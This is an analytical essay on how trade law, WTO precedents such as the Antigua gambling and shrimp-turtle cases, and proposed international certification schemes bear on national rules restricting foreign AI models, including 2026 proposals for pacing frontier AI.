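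A duty to test models before sale is compatible with equal treatment if it applies to Mistral and OpenAI alike. A ban on models from one country violates equal treatment unless an exception covers it. The main GATS duties do not apply to government purchasing, so the American order to civilian agencies was fairly safe from a WTO complaint. A ban on all business use of Chinese models would be at greater risk of one.

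GATS has general exceptions for measures necessary to protect public morals or public order, human life and health, or privacy. Its security exception also lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. Trager and colleagues cite that wording as support for restrictions on AI. They are probably too optimistic, because the exception covers only certain situations, such as war or an emergency in international relations, and WTO panels have insisted on checking whether one existed. In 2022 a panel rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium met the condition.

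Trager and colleagues describe a four-part test for whether a measure is "necessary" under the general exceptions: how important the public interest is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much the measure restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Protecting people from a model that helps with biological weapons is plainly important, but it is harder to show that a measure contributes to that protection. If a country blocked a developer's API while anyone could download the same model, the developer's government would argue that the block achieved nothing. It could also propose a less restrictive alternative, such as accepting safety tests that a competent laboratory abroad had already carried out.

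### The online gambling case

The closest precedent for banning a foreign online service is a dispute over betting websites. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, had licensed online casinos that served American customers, and it said their 1999 revenue equaled more than a tenth of its economy. American federal laws prohibited the business, and Antigua complained to the WTO in 2003.

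A panel of trade judges ruled in November 2004 that the United States had broken a promise to open its market to gambling services. The panel accepted that the American laws protected public morals, since they were meant to deal with organised crime, fraud and gambling by children. But it decided that the laws were not necessary, because the United States had refused to consult Antigua about other ways of addressing these concerns.

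In April 2005, the Appellate Body upheld the panel's finding on public morals but reversed its finding on consultations, according to the WTO. A government may therefore ban a foreign online service without first negotiating with the supplier's country. The Appellate Body also found that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals. The United States still lost, because the exception does not protect a measure that discriminates without good reason. Another American law, on horse racing, appeared to let domestic companies take bets remotely.

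A government that blocks foreign AI services for failing a safety test would have a strong case under this ruling, as long as it also blocked domestic services that failed the same test. Exempting a national champion, or never checking it, would undermine that case. Indonesia's block on Grok would be easier to defend if Indonesia treated local image generators the same way.

Many AI rules concern how a model was made, and a dispute over shrimp imports helps show when trade law allows such rules. American law barred shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing fleets to use devices that let sea turtles escape from nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim but faulted the United States for demanding essentially the same programme from every country and for negotiating seriously with only some of them. The United States revised its guidelines to accept other programmes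 that protected turtles about as well, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld them. So a state can make sales conditional on production methods abroad if it accepts other methods that work equally well. The case arose under the agreement on goods, but its reasoning should carry over to AI supplied as a service, since the exceptions in the services agreement use similar language.

### Rulings that nobody can enforce

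Antigua gained almost nothing from its WTO victory over the United States, which kept its ban and set about withdrawing its promise on gambling services. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, though it had asked for $3.4 billion. It could suspend protection of American copyrights and other intellectual property, because tariffs on American imports would have hurt its own people more. The WTO gave final authorisation in 2013, but Antigua never used it.

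Since December 2019 even a ruling of that kind has been hard to obtain, because the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body until the body had too few members to hear cases. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal, which now keeps the ruling from taking effect. The United States did this with the decision on steel and aluminium.

Some WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan and Brazil, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. If the EU banned Chinese models, China could get a binding ruling on the ban. The United States has not joined, so it cannot get a binding ruling against the AI Act, and other members cannot get one against its tariffs. A WTO panel accepted Section 301 in 1999 only because the United States had committed to go through the WTO before acting on its own findings, and that assurance means little without a working appeal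 system.

The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU respond to economic pressure from another country by restricting that country's services, investment and access to public contracts. The EU did not use it against the American threats of 2025. So for now, trade law is more useful for designing a rule that other countries will accept as fair than for protection against a large country that objects to it.

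### One state against a group

A state that cannot rely on a court can still act jointly with other states. Suppose a developer with no assets in the states concerned earns €1,000 million a year worldwide, and a rule requiring months of outside testing would cost it €100 million a year. Nobody can collect a fine from it, so p is zero. A state that blocks it removes half the profit it makes there, so q is 0.5. With these figures, the formula used earlier gives the results below.

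| States with the rule | Profit at stake (€m) | Comply | Withdraw | Ignore | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, with 5% | 50 | −50 | 0 | 25 | Ignore |
| Four, with 20% | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | Comply or ignore |
| Eight, with 40% | 400 | 300 | 0 | 200 | Comply |

The single state cannot make the developer comply, however well it enforces the rule, because compliance costs twice what the state's market is worth. Even if the state blocked access perfectly, the developer would do as well by withdrawing as by ignoring the rule. Eight such states acting together get full compliance with the same mediocre blocking.

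This depends on the eight having the same rule, or accepting one another's tests, so that the developer pays the €100 million once. If each demanded its own tests at that price, the developer would face the choice in the first row eight times and ignore all eight. Even with a shared rule, if four members gave in to tariff threats, the developer would have no clear reason to comply with the other four.

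Even a market of this size gives limited leverage. If the rule cost the developer €500 million, perhaps because the delay would let a rival overtake it, complying would leave it €100 million worse off than withdrawing, so it would withdraw and continue to ignore the rule.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose a scheme to keep such a group together, in which states create an International AI Organization to certify countries while national regulators supervise companies. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* summarizes the plan.

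A country would first pass laws that meet an agreed minimum. In one version, it would require licences for three activities: developing models with more than about 10²⁴ operations, running a company that uses large amounts of computing to train models, and operating a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would submit their training plans in advance, and data centres would have to refuse unlicensed customers. The scheme would cover only civilian AI.

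The organisation would then audit the country to check whether the laws existed and whether the regulator could enforce them, and would publish the result by granting or refusing a certificate. It would not normally enter laboratories, partly because countries with leading developers would fear that foreign inspectors might learn trade secrets. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it, but would itself punish any that broke the rules.

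Trager and colleagues propose a certification scheme whose member states would refuse to import AI products if any uncertified country was in the supply chain. Members could also refuse to export AI chips to uncertified countries. Most treaties rely on each member having the political will to punish offenders, and members are tempted to leave the burden to others. Under this scheme, the import ban would be a condition of certification, so a member that stopped enforcing it would lose its certificate.

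Ordinary market access rules mostly begin to bind a developer when it sells something, but this certification design would use the threat of lost sales to regulate development too. To keep its certificate, the developer's home country would have to supervise training and, if members agreed, internal use.

### The aviation and money-laundering models

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and other countries decide what to do with the findings. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs its own assessments against the same standards and can bar a country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft and navigation explain some of the drop, so we cannot tell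 from these figures how much the audits achieved.

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989, does the same for laws against money laundering. It uses 11 outcomes to judge whether a country's system works in practice, and puts countries that fail on a "grey" or "black" list, which makes banks elsewhere wary of them. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, although Trager and colleagues caution that it is hard to measure whether money laundering itself has declined.

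Both bodies began quickly. Governments negotiated the aviation convention in about a month in 1944, and Trager and colleagues thought that a summit could start a process to settle the structure of an AI body within six months. No such body existed by December 2026, mainly for a reason they had already identified. Powerful countries share an interest in safe aircraft and in limiting nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI differ.

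### A large country that stays out

Members could refuse Kenyan AI products with almost no harm to themselves if Kenya failed its audit, but if the United States stayed out, they would have to give up ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Read literally, the ban would also cover any product that an American model had helped to make, and few software companies still write their code without one. The ban would hurt members so much that the United States could reasonably expect them not to enforce it, and it could impose tariffs to deter them further.

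The money-laundering system has the same weakness. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist it despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Aviation is a more hopeful case. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft, then the EU did. The American regulator, which had at first defended the plane, followed a day after the EU. Foreign regulators could act against an important American product because two similar crashes had happened within five months, and because airlines could fly other aircraft while they waited.

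A group of states would have a better chance of acting together against one AI model after a serious incident, while their businesses switched to a competitor, than of excluding a whole country's AI industry. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small club of aligned countries, which could agree sooner and share sensitive information more easily. They accept that other states would see it as less legitimate than a broader group and might follow its standards less. A club made up only of countries that buy AI from abroad would have market power but little technical knowledge. Including the United States would give it plenty of both.

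For open-weight models, the scheme would work better than a sales rule inside certified countries, because the regulator would see a large model before the developer could publish it. Moonshot's Kimi K2, trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, would have needed a licence under the suggested threshold. But if China stayed out, a Chinese developer could still publish, and members would have to try to trace copies. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods. As with ordinary sales rules, members could bind banks and cloud platforms but not private users.

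### Plans for pacing AI in 2026

Several proposals in 2026 aimed to slow the development of the most capable models, so they had to deal with countries that might not take part. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes moving from voluntary commitments by each company, to common standards and limits among companies in democracies, to coordination with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows. It combines its approach to China with continued export controls.

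Amodei's November essay set out principles for legislation, including independent testing and a limit on how quickly companies may use AI to improve AI. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026), the principles would let a government block internal training runs as well as releases, and are meant for countries outside the United States too. If Brazil adopted them, only its power to block releases would affect an American developer.

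On China, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asked Congress for the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. All three bills concern exports of chips or chipmaking machines. They would limit what Chinese developers can build without setting conditions on what those developers sell.

A position paper that Anthropic published in July comes closer to a market access rule. In it, the company opposed a blanket ban on open-weight models and called for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. It also welcomed industry proposals to apply such tests regardless of a model's country of origin. An American law like this would treat foreign and domestic models equally, as the gambling ruling requires. It would benefit Anthropic commercially, since free Chinese models compete with its own, but that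 is no argument against testing them. But American hosts and businesses would have to do the testing if Moonshot declined, which is a difficulty with any rule on the use of open weights.

The international declarations are less demanding. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. The call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Neither initiative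 would close a market to developers from countries that stay out.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article by Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. That would put pressure on China's whole economy, which has far more to lose than any developer has in AI sales. But China's controls on rare earths in 2025 brought an American concession within weeks, so Beijing has good reason to think it could withstand such a threat or retaliate. A pacing deal would also have to offer China something it wanted, because no share of foreign sales is likely to be worth as much to it as keeping up in AI.
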